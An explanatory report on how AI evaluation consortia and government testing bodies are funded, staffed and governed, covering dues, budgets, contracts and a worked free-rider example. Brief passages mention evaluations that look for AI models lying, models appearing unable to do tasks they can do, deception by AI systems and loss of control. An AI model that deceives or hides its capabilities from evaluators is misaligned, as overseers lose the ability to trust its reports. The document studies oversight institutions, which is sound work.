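# How shared AI evaluation consortia are funded and staffed, and why some stall

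## What a shared evaluation consortium is

A shared evaluation consortium is a standing arrangement in which several AI laboratories or institutes pool money, staff, models or tests to evaluate AI systems. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Most of this testing is of models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies are rivals and already test their own models, so their reasons for working together need some explanation.

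### What an evaluation needs

To evaluate an AI system, researchers give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Others look for undesirable behaviour, such as lying, or examine a company's safety procedures. A bad result may lead the developer to add safeguards or hold back a release.

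The ingredients are harder to come by. An evaluator needs access to the model, computing to run it, test material, skilled people and time.

Anyone can test a public AI product, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful assurance also requires non-public information, which may include a model's internals, records of its training and interviews with staff. Developers control access to this information. Those who grant it typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from more auditing, so its recommendations call for more caution than its account of the contracts.

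Using more test items and repeated trials makes an evaluation's statistics more reliable but takes more computing, time and money. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, discusses this trade-off throughout. The guide is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test AI systems they did not build. Evaluators also have to adjust prompts and settings until the model performs about as well as it can, a process called capability elicitation. Otherwise, a model may appear unable to do a task that it can do.

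Tests become less useful over time. A test no longer distinguishes the leading models once they all score near the top, and a model's score means little once it has trained on the questions. Evaluators can slow the second problem by keeping questions or answers private. Writing specialist tests also requires experts. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 expert-validated questions on laboratory methods, with original micrographs and photographs. Automatic grading still requires people, since evaluators following the network's guide must check machine grades against human judgements on a sample. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported from a meeting of the network in San Diego that evaluators "do not have unlimited finances, people and time".

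Sharing a test saves money when it costs a lot to build and little to reuse. If five laboratories each build their own virology test, for example, most of the spending on four of them is wasted. Common tests also make results comparable. Results are hard to compare at present because assessors structure their studies inconsistently for lack of technical standards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, has acknowledged. Sharing can also combine expertise. Where no single organisation knows enough about both biology and computer security, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or a consortium.

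A developer gives up little by contributing to a common question bank, but much more by opening an unreleased model to a body that includes its competitors. Consortia can therefore be expected to pool tests, documents and working hours more readily than models, and the cases below support this. Sharing a flawed test doesn't fix it, and everyone who adopts it gets the same errors. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

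### Three tests for a consortium

In general usage a consortium is a group of entities, not necessarily alike, that come together around a common cause and achieve what they could hardly achieve alone. That is too loose to be useful here, because it would admit a well-run conference. Three tests narrow it:

- Participation: several laboratories or institutes take part.
- Pooling: the participants put resources into common use, and do not merely deal separately with the same outsider.
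- Permanence: the participants intend the arrangement to outlast a single project.

The host is the legal body that employs a consortium's staff, holds its money and signs its agreements. An in-kind contribution is support in the form of staff time, computing, data or model access instead of cash. Evaluations rely heavily on these contributions, so a budget that records only cash will miss much of their support.

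### Six bodies against the definition

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are the AI developers themselves. Its *Annual Report* describes an "industry-supported non-profit" whose board has one executive each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum convenes experts, writes guidance on evaluating models for biological and other severe risks, and supports outside researchers who build tests, including SecureBio. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

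So the Forum meets all three tests. It pools money, knowledge and test material, but the report describes no programme in which the Forum itself tests members' models, so it is not a joint laboratory.

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that builds benchmarks (standard tests with comparable scores), comes closer to that description. According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, its working group on safety collects tests, assembles them into benchmarks for particular uses, and develops a platform for testing systems and viewing the scores. An engineer at Google and an academic at Eindhoven chair the group. MLCommons grew out of an earlier consortium, MLPerf, so it is clearly permanent, and its purpose is pooling. Participation is looser, because anyone may volunteer without previous experience, and attending a weekly half-hour meeting does not commit a volunteer's employer to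 anything. MLCommons fits the description, but the strength of a laboratory's involvement depends on how much of its employees' time it is willing to give.

The NIST AI Consortium is hard to classify because it is so broad. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced it in 2023 and brought together more than 280 organisations, which join by signing a research agreement with the agency. NIST (2024) listed Palantir, Pfizer, Regions Bank and the Society of Actuaries Research Institute alongside the developer Stability AI and evaluators such as RAND and SecureBio. A later NIST list includes the Frontier Model Forum, itself a consortium. The members do not test models as a single group. When NIST renamed the body in May 2026 and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, it explained that six task groups do the work, on matters such as evaluation methods, draft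 standards and documentation templates. The consortium meets the criteria of participation and permanence but only partly meets that of pooling, because members contribute technical knowledge to common methods but running tests together is at most a small part of the programme.

In November 2024, ten governments and blocs set up a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, whatever their current official names. The founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom coordinates it, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and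 evaluation science*. Members compare methods and have run joint testing exercises, and in 2026 they finished their first guide to best practice. AISI (2026) also describes a meeting in Seoul that year that included industry and civil society. The network passes all three tests, with institutes in the place of laboratories. It mainly pools the work of people whom the member governments already employ.

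The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of third-party evaluators, with an entirely different membership from the similarly named Frontier Model Forum. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce founded and chairs the association, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announcement lists speakers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute on the programme for the public launch. The association published a standard for independent evaluations in December 2025. In September 2026 it published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the terms under which outside evaluators should work inside developers.

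The members wrote these rules for evaluators together. The association meets the permanence criterion but only partly meets the pooling one, because shared rules are not a pool of tests, computing or models. Whether it meets the participation criterion is open to dispute. It has twelve members, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that they are much less separate than that number suggests. He points to recurring names on their boards, including a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and to common roots in charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that directs donations towards causes including AI risk. He allows that there are exceptions, and the overlap does not make the twelve organisations one, but his argument shows why the number of members is a poor measure of how many independent views a body contains.

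METR, an evaluator that began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, does not meet the definition because it is one organisation with several partners, funded by donations. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it reports that these companies gave it model access and tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. This resembles in-kind contributions to a common evaluator, but each company dealt with METR, and nothing in these arrangements required the companies to deal with one another or to share what they had supplied. METR is still relevant to shared evaluation because it can use the expertise it gains with one developer when it works with the next. A developer that wants the benefit of a consortium without working with its rivals may prefer this arrangement.

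### The consortium that researchers proposed in 2023

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, October 2023) proposed a single body to coordinate developers, evaluators and governments, citing several faults in the system at the time. None of the six bodies is as ambitious as this plan.

There were few evaluators, and they were similar. The paper listed six and found that only RAND had a strong record of objective research. It found that the others had close ties to the laboratories they assessed, but acknowledged that these ties are hard to avoid when people with the right skills tend to know each other.

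Adding evaluators would not be enough, because they could compete by lowering their standards. If a law required developers to obtain an accredited evaluation before releasing a model, the evaluator with the lowest standards would offer the same permission for less trouble and win the customers. Because it would report few risks, it would have even less reason to invest in finding them. This is plausible, but the paper's evidence for it is thin. The paper cites press reports about how Facebook and Google treated inconvenient findings from their own staff, not cases of outside evaluators undercutting one another.

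The remaining problems were in coordination. Evaluators might duplicate each other's work on one danger, such as deception by AI systems, while nobody studied another. They had no common forum, definitions or reporting standards, so they learned of each other's findings through personal contacts or by searching masses of preprints. Nobody had settled how developers should respond together when a test revealed a dangerous capability. The paper also predicted that demand for evaluations would soon outgrow supply, since within 18 months some organisations would be able to train systems up to a hundred times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

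Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave their consortium three jobs: to act as go-between for the parties, to set standards quickly, and to advise regulators, including by certifying evaluators. In outline, it would have worked like this:

1. A developer applies to the consortium before training a new system.
2. The consortium classes the system as "frontier" or "fringe", chiefly by the scale of its training. Frontier systems undergo continuous adversarial testing for unexpected abilities. Fringe systems, which resemble earlier generations, face equally strict but already proven tests.
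3. The consortium assigns evaluators who hold certificates for particular kinds of risk, and might fix their prices.
4. Each evaluator reports and recommends approval or rejection.
5. A newly discovered danger prompts a coordinated response and a revision of the standards.

The third step is the most important. If the consortium picks the evaluator, a developer cannot shop around for a lenient one, and if it fixes the price, evaluators have no reason to concentrate on the risks that pay best. This step also raises the most obvious legal problem, since the paper acknowledges that price fixing might need a mandate from regulators or an exception from US antitrust law. The paper leaves open whether developers would be full members or, because of their conflicts of interest, members without a say in decisions, and whether the money would come from developers, governments or both.

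The paper noted that researchers at Google DeepMind thought developers' own teams were best suited to evaluate capabilities. It responded that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities that are at least as sensitive. This is a good reply to the claim that outsiders cannot handle secrets, but it is weaker on whether developers would have agreed, because nuclear inspectors work under a treaty and the proposed consortium had none.

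The paper ended with a six-step plan that ran from gathering comments, through a workshop and fundraising, to founding the body. Three years later, parts of the design exist in different places, but no single body combines them. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers the exchange of warnings, but only among developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, NIST and the international network all work on standards, as does the Appia Foundation, a Linux Foundation project. Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Creates the Appia Foundation to Establish Standardized Specifications* reports that the foundation writes specifications for assessing AI systems and that its initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

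Certification has moved more slowly. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an accreditation programme and a body to oversee the auditors. In September California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Evaluators still sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to the same report. None of the six bodies has the power to assign an evaluator to a developer, which the 2023 design included to stop the race to the bottom.

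The six differ as much in their upkeep as in their purpose:

| Body | Host | Main payer | Source of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Itself, a non-profit | Member developers | Own staff, with experts from member firms |
| MLCommons safety group | MLCommons | Member organisations | Volunteers, many with outside employers |
| NIST AI Consortium | NIST | US government, with in-kind contributions from members | NIST and member organisations |
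| International network of institutes | No single host; the UK coordinates | Member governments | Member institutes |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Unclear; Transluce chairs it | Unclear | Member evaluators |
| METR | Itself, a non-profit | Donors | Own staff |

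## Membership money from developers

The most direct way for developers to pay for shared evaluation is through an association they belong to, such as the Frontier Model Forum or MLCommons. Both file public tax returns, so anyone can check roughly how much they collect and how they spend it.

### How a membership association works

A company that joins pays dues, a yearly fee that often depends on its size. In return it gets a say in running the association, typically a vote and a chance to place someone on the board. Companies may also give extra money as sponsorship, normally for a particular project. Dues continue until a member resigns, but sponsorship ends with the project unless the sponsor renews it. Because board members come from the member companies, they approve a budget that their own employers fund.

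Unlike charities, both bodies fall under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar groups that exist to improve conditions for an industry. Such a group pays no income tax on its dues, but donors cannot deduct their gifts to it, as ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* notes. This matters little to companies, which can generally treat dues as a business expense, but it gives private donors more reason to give elsewhere. MLCommons' returns for 2020 to 2024 record contributions only in 2022, when they totaled $100,000.

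### The Frontier Model Forum's accounts

Fees from member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Our mission*. The Forum reports operating revenue of $2m in fiscal 2024 and $3m in fiscal 2025. Its spending appears to have been 55% programmes, 42% administration and 3% development in 2024, and 61%, 35% and 4% in 2025. "Development" seems to mean recruiting members, since the Forum's tax return uses that heading for its work on membership criteria and applications.

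The return covers the Forum's first year of operation, from July 2023 to June 2024. Siviq, a website that republishes such filings, shows $2,000,000 in dues and $1,026,420 in spending, so the Forum kept nearly half of what it collected. It spent $288,172 on officers' pay, $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising, which look like the costs of opening an office. The Forum paid no grants. Outside researchers got support from the AI Safety Fund, which is separate and also took money from philanthropists. The return's headcount of one covers the 2023 calendar year and was soon out of date, because the executive director started in October 2023 and the first employee under him in March 2024. The return labels the whole period fiscal 2023, so the $2m in the annual report may be the same money under another label, or the next year's.

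The Forum does not publish what each firm pays. The figures would fit equal dues of $500,000, with the four founding members together paying $2m, and six members together paying $3m after Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The return also lists $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of the year. Equal dues are only an inference, and unequal dues could produce the same totals. If the dues are equal, one resignation would cost the Forum a sixth of its income.

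Each voting member appoints one director. The six directors in the annual report are Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, and an Amazon director with a broader title covering AI and machine learning at its cloud business. None of their titles suggests that they run evaluations. The return lists about an hour of work a week for each company director in the first year, so the executive director presumably ran the Forum day to day while the companies set its limits.

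The entry rules also limit how much the Forum can raise. For membership, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum intends this to admit developers that trail the leaders by some months, but very few companies can meet even this standard. An association open to any firm that uses AI could collect dues from thousands, while the Forum can grow mainly by charging the same few firms more.

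The money mostly pays for documents and meetings. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds, third-party assessments and multilingual evaluations. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it answers government requests for comment, and the list includes testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, so members can also present shared views to the US government. This is a reasonable amount of work for $2m or $3m a year, but that budget would be small for a body that had to test models.

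### MLCommons: more members and a bigger test

MLCommons has a much wider base. MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* counts over 125 members and affiliates, which include startups, academics and nonprofits as well as large companies. The group began with tests of computing speed, and now has ten benchmark suites. Its income has grown every year since 2020:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
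|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.37m | $0.60m | $0.77m |
| 2021 | $2.32m | $1.37m | $1.72m |
| 2022 | $2.99m | $1.69m | $3.68m |
| 2023 | $4.14m | $2.91m | $4.91m |
| 2024 | $7.82m | $8.17m | $4.55m |

In late 2024, MLCommons' *Join Our Community* listed annual fees of $75,000 for companies with 500 or more employees and $15,000 for those with 10 to 499, plus a one-time initiation fee equal to the annual fee. MLCommons' *Get Involved*, a later page, lists annual fees of $90,000 and $18,000, alongside a notice that fees would rise in June 2025. Academics join free and can vote, while large government agencies and nonprofits pay the full $90,000 but can't vote.

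MLCommons calls itself "member-funded", which is true only if sponsorship counts as member funding. Its 2024 return, also on Siviq, shows $4,431,374 from sponsorship and $3,112,218 from dues. More than half of the year's revenue therefore came from sponsors who had no standing obligation to pay again. Spending nearly tripled, with most of it going to outside contractors, and MLCommons ran its first deficit in the five years, of $349,067. At the end of the year others owed it $2,165,000, up from $605,000 a year earlier. Its cash and savings would have covered about six months of spending at the 2024 rate, which is far from a crisis but less than its revenue growth would lead one to expect.

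Part of the increase probably came from safety work, although the return does not separate costs by project. Google, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm funded the first phase of the AI safety working group, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability Prompt EOI*. Only Google and Meta are frontier developers, and the other three are best known for chips. In mid-2024, MLCommons used the same page to seek paid suppliers of test prompts. The larger of two possible contracts was for about 50,000 prompts in each of English, French, Simplified Chinese and Hindi, covering every hazard on MLCommons' list, by October 1. Volunteers could hardly have written that many in a few months.

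The result was AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how readily a chat system gives harmful answers to malicious or vulnerable users. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* explains how version 1.0 works. Testers prompt the system in 12 hazard categories, for example by asking for help making explosives. Specially tuned AI models then judge the responses, and the system gets an overall grade and one for each hazard. The benchmark has over 24,000 prompts. Half are public, for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half private for official tests.

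AILuminate is meant for general-purpose chat in low-risk settings. A good grade is useful to a bank that wants to put a chatbot on its website, but a developer can't use it to find out whether its next model could help someone build a biological weapon. The sponsors got a widely usable product that mostly does not cover the most severe risks.

### Charging for tests instead of asking for sponsors

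In February 2026, MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by a coalition that includes KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme has a service that runs the benchmarks for developers before release, a risk label that non-specialists can read, and a framework for adapting the tests to other languages and industries. The announcement contains no prices and no mention of Intel, Meta or NVIDIA, although its list of backers may be incomplete.

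If MLCommons charges for official tests or labels, customers will pay to have their own products tested, and pay again when those products change. Sponsors pay before the benchmark exists and get no particular result in return. Sponsorship is therefore suited to funding the development of a benchmark, and certification fees to funding its maintenance, provided that enough customers come. The private prompts make charging possible, because a company can practise on the public half for free but cannot give itself an official grade.

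If an official test cost $20,000, an invented price, MLCommons would have to sell about 220 a year to match its 2024 sponsorship income. Version 1.0 launched with results for a little over 13 systems. There are too few frontier developers to make up the difference, so most customers would have to be companies that build products on those developers' models. The announcement is accordingly addressed to risk and compliance staff, and mentions finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Fees would tend to shift the benchmark further towards the problems of ordinary business customers.

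Developers who might pay for membership have other choices. The British Standards Institution launched three AI assessment schemes in October 2026, one of which tests chatbots and similar applications for correctness and toxicity, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The institution cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after outside validation. Because the institution sells that service, the figure is weak evidence of what anyone will pay.

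Some benchmark bodies already combine membership fees with audit fees. LDBC, which benchmarks graph databases, charges sponsors £8,800 a year and ordinary commercial members £2,200, according to LDBC's *becoming a member*. Non-sponsors also pay £2,000 for each audit of their results, while sponsors pay nothing extra, so a commercial member saves money by becoming a sponsor once it needs four audits a year. This encourages frequent customers to become sponsors, but it also gives them the closest relationship with the body. Certification also has a more general conflict of interest, because whoever pays for a grade wants a good one.

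### The free-rider problem

Once a test suite is public, any firm can use it, whether or not the firm helped pay for it. This gives every firm a reason to let the others pay, even when all of them want the suite.

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluation suite costs $6m to build and is worth $2.5m to each of six firms, mainly because it saves them work they would otherwise do themselves. The firms that pay split the cost equally and publish the suite.

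| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1.0m | $1.5m | Nobody stays out |
| 5 | $1.2m | $1.3m | $2.5m |
| 4 | $1.5m | $1.0m | $2.5m |
| 3 | $2.0m | $0.5m | $2.5m |
| 2 | $3.0m | A loss of $0.5m, so they don't build it | Nothing |

The suite is worth building because it costs $6m and provides $15m of value. If all six firms pay, each comes out $1.5m ahead. If one drops out and the other five carry on, the firm that left comes out $2.5m ahead, which is $1m better than if it had stayed, and each of the others is $0.2m worse off. The incentive to leave grows as the group shrinks, from $1.2m for a firm leaving a group of five to $1.5m for one leaving a group of four.

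Firms stop leaving when three payers remain. If one of those three left, the other two would lose money by continuing, so they would abandon the suite and the firm that left would lose its $0.5m gain. Three firms therefore have reason to keep paying while the other three use the suite for free. Deciding which three pay is difficult because every firm would rather use the suite for free. If they all wait to see who commits first, nobody builds it.

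Shared tests can still get built despite the free-rider problem, but few firms are likely to pay for tests that many use, and those firms will probably be hard to find. Upkeep is even harder to fund, because the suite needs new questions every year and firms have the same reason to let others pay each time, after the novelty has gone.

In AILuminate's early history, only five companies funded the working group, though more than 60 organisations contributed to it, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many gave their employees' time, which may be worth more than a cheque, so it would be unfair to call them all free riders. Microsoft was also among the named backers of the 2026 programme.

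The example assumes that the firms value the suite equally. A firm that valued it at $7m would build it alone and gain $1m even if nobody else paid. Something like this may explain Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and tools that NVIDIA developed with Microsoft and other partners and released on GitHub, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains if businesses feel safe enough to use more AI. A firm in that position can give tests away without a consortium to pay for them, but it then has a large say in what they measure.

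A compulsory levy would solve the problem by removing the choice to stay out, but a voluntary association has to offer its members something outsiders cannot get.

### Do members pay for reputation and influence?

The usual reply to the free-rider argument is that, even if the tests are free, only paying members get the reputational benefit of belonging and a say over standards.

Some associations openly offer influence in return for membership fees. Full members of the Storage Performance Council pay $12,000 a year and can vote on benchmark specifications and appoint a director, according to SPC. At DMTF, which writes standards for managing computer systems, members in the $32,000 tier set its direction and have the final vote on what it publishes, while those who pay $14,000 or $8,000 do neither. An early 2024 version of MLCommons' *Join Our Community* listed "access to and influence on"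 its working groups among the benefits of joining. At the Frontier Model Forum, membership comes with a seat on the board.

Reputation matters too, especially for MLCommons' older speed tests. Paid members can publish official results and get help marketing them, and their logos appear on the website. A chip company whose product does well can show the results to customers. This may partly explain why three chip companies helped pay for the safety group, since they already had good commercial reasons to be in MLCommons and sponsoring another of its projects was a small further step.

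Members also get some legal protection. Rivals who work together risk antitrust lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can normally collect three times its losses. A 1993 US law limits the damages for joint ventures that register with the government. In January 2026, MLCommons notified the Department of Justice of membership changes to extend this protection. Forum members also get each other's warnings about threats, while outsiders get only the published briefs.

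The reply therefore explains why companies join, but it is less convincing on how a shared safety test gets enough money. Dues buy votes on how MLCommons as a whole is run, which is quite different from choosing the test's questions. Anyone can take part in the AILuminate working group without being a member, and even an academic who pays nothing can chair a group. A developer that wants to influence the safety benchmark can send an engineer to the meetings without paying the $90,000 in dues.

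Members who join for the sake of their reputation also have little reason to pay more than the standard fee when the association needs more money, because that fee already gets them the logo. The Forum could raise more by relaxing its requirement for a record on safety, but membership would then be a weaker sign of quality, and existing members would have less reason to stay.

Influence over standards matters most when the standards are binding, and a plan reported in September 2026 suggests that developers know this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a separate body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays a report by The Information. It would set rules for reporting safety incidents and qualifications for the auditors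 who examine the companies' own models. The planners have not agreed on whether it should also test models. Some want it to because they think the US government's testing centre has too few resources.

The account does not mention a budget or funder, and the plan may change before anything opens. But the three companies make up half of the Forum's membership, and they apparently think setting these rules requires a new organisation. If the new organisation opens and takes over the work on standards, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will have to decide whether to join it too, and whether Forum membership is still worth paying for.

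## Government money and government hosts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an AI safety institute within NIST whose government employees test models from several companies. Some planners of the Standards Authority consider it short of resources. CAISI is separate from the NIST AI Consortium, which NIST only hosts and whose members bring their own staff and data. Governments can also buy evaluation from outsiders, as the European Union's AI Office does.

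### Joining the NIST AI Consortium

An organisation applies by sending NIST a letter of interest that states the role it wants, its expertise, and the products, services or data it would bring. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes. Applicants should leave out trade secrets, because NIST will not treat anything in the letter as confidential. NIST expects to review new applicants about twice a year, according to the Federal Register notice of 29 May that relaunched the consortium under its present name (NIST, 2026, 91 FR 32007).

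NIST screens applicants. According to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, foreign organisations can join but individuals can't, and NIST accepts organisations with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) reports that the first call for members drew over 600 letters by mid-January 2024. About 200 organisations were members at the launch, and even the later membership is less than half the number of letters. Many letters may therefore not have led to membership, unless some organisations sent more than one.

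A successful applicant signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the contract US federal laboratories use to work with outside parties. By law, a laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities under a CRADA but cannot give its partners money. An evaluator that is short of funds therefore has to find a donor or a customer to pay for the hours its staff spend on the consortium.

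The CRADA must name every participant, including those who help only informally or briefly. To add someone, a member must get an amendment, and the newcomer can't start until NIST has returned the signed copy. This is reasonable for a group that discusses chemical and biological security, but it makes bringing in a specialist slow, and evaluators often need one for only a week.

NIST expects members to contribute technical expertise in at least one listed field, such as measurement, security vulnerabilities or test methods. It also lists models, data, products, project infrastructure and workshop space as contributions. Neither the application page nor the FAQs mention a fee, so any fee would be in the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

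These in-kind contributions could be large. As an invented example, if each of 280 members lent one employee for one day a week, the consortium would have the labour of 56 full-time people, compared with the equivalent of 82 full-time staff in NIST's whole AI programme in fiscal 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether the real contribution is close to 56, because NIST's budget does not count members' time.

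NIST mostly contributes organisation. In its original call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), it offered a place to exchange information, shared research projects, and a way to assess test systems and prototypes. It also employs the consortium's manager and the officials who handle the agreements. The published terms, unlike those of MLCommons, mention no vote for members, and NIST can change the activities to suit the government's current priorities.

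The amended CRADA also states that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Microsoft, Google and OpenAI are members, according to MeriTalk, and this clause makes membership easy for them because they can help write test methods without submitting a product for testing. It also means the largest body in this field by membership will not report whether a particular commercial model is dangerous.

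### Who owns the results, and who may talk about them

NIST leaves the consortium's intellectual property terms to the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and gives the template to qualifying applicants. Federal law limits what those terms can be. If a member's employee invents something during the joint work, the member can normally keep the invention, but the government gets a free licence to use it for its own purposes. The laboratory can also protect commercially sensitive results from disclosure for up to five years.

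Patents matter less here than in most federal research, and confidentiality matters more, because evaluation work mainly produces questions, data and documents. Five years is long compared with the useful life of an AI test, but a member with a valuable private question bank would still want to know exactly who else in such a large group could see it.

The published rules on publicity are much stricter. Members may describe the consortium in public only with a set paragraph that NIST wrote. On social media, they can repost only NIST's announcements, and they must clear any opinion article with NIST before publishing it. Research papers may fall under separate terms in the CRADA.

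Some of these rules are reasonable, because without them a company could advertise its membership as if the government had approved its chatbot. The set paragraph includes a sentence denying any endorsement. But the 2023 notice promised that the work would be "open and transparent", and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Only members receive the full list of current activities. If NIST publishes little and members can't supply the missing information, outsiders have no good way to judge whether the donated labour produces anything useful.

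### Institutes that test many companies' models

AISI, the UK institute, had a budget of about £66m a year as of January 2026. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86m, roughly eight times CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026. The comparison is not exact, because AISI also funds outside research and CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, but adjusting for these differences is unlikely to close the gap.

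CAISI's money is a small part of NIST's budget. For fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), a stopgap law held NIST's research funding at $857m, and NIST planned to spend $18m of that on AI and quantum technology combined. CAISI's share for that year is unclear. For 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55m on AI, including up to $10m through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST's budget office gives slightly higher figures. For 2027, the administration has asked for far more, Gates and Szakal told the agency's advisers in June (*NIST Budget Update*, 2026).

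| Fiscal year and stage | CAISI | All NIST work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Congress's direction | Up to $10m | At least $55m |
| 2026, NIST's budget figures | $11.0m | $56.0m |
| 2027, administration's request | $28.0m | $73.0m |
| 2027, House committee's bill | $20m | No figure |

The entire 2027 increase would go to CAISI, leaving the rest of NIST's AI work with $45m in both years. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 34 new positions under the increase, equivalent to 25 people working for the full year. Excluding an adjustment for inflation, the increase is $16.1m, or about $640,000 for each of those 25. Federal salaries are far lower, so more than half of the money is probably for computing, contracts and other costs.

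The last row of the table, unlike the others, shows a proposed authorisation. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20m a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The committee's chairman said he would support a higher figure. An authorisation permits Congress to spend money but does not provide any, so Congress would still have to fund the centre each year through an appropriations law.

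Neither institute has the power to demand a model from a developer. In August 2024 the US institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. AISI also tests models under voluntary arrangements. The developer provides access and the government pays the testers, who may know classified facts about weapons or hacking. The developer therefore gets an outside check without having to hire people with that knowledge.

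A government-funded institute has no paying client to please, but it still depends on the companies for access to their models. A developer that disliked a report could legally offer less testing time before the next release, or a more restricted version of the model. The institute then has to choose between publishing everything it finds and keeping its access. There is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has softened a finding for this reason, but the pressure exists as long as developers control access, and a larger budget wouldn't remove it.

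Models with open weights are an exception because anyone can download and run them, so CAISI can test them without asking the developer. Gates and Szakal list analyzing leading Chinese models, many of which have open weights, among the uses of the 2027 money. The US government may therefore find it easiest to publish blunt findings about foreign models.

### Buying evaluation from outsiders

Governments can avoid some hiring by paying specialists, though the best-known American attempt barely resembled a purchase. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests models, as its first authorised third-party evaluator. The two would design tests together. Developers could then have Scale run the tests if they wished, and decide whether to share the results with the institute. Scale announced the arrangement without giving a contract price, and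 presented it as a way for the government to extend testing without building everything itself.

Under the plan, government scientists would help set the method, a private firm would supply the capacity, and a small developer could get a credible test without negotiating with a federal agency. But the developer still made the two most important choices, whether to take the test and whether the institute would see the result, so a company that expected a bad score could decline to be tested.

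It is unclear whether any developer used the arrangement. Both parties changed within months. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as CAISI, and Meta agreed to pay about $14bn for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Meta is a frontier developer, so rivals using the arrangement would have had to send unreleased models to a firm nearly half owned by a competitor. A government that authorises a private evaluator needs a rule for what happens when the evaluator's ownership changes, and none was announced here.

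The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has gone about it differently. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety worth about €9.1m, divided into six lots. Five covered types of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation
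- wider risks to society.

The remaining lot was for software to evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The work includes modelling how each kind of harm could arise and building tests for it.

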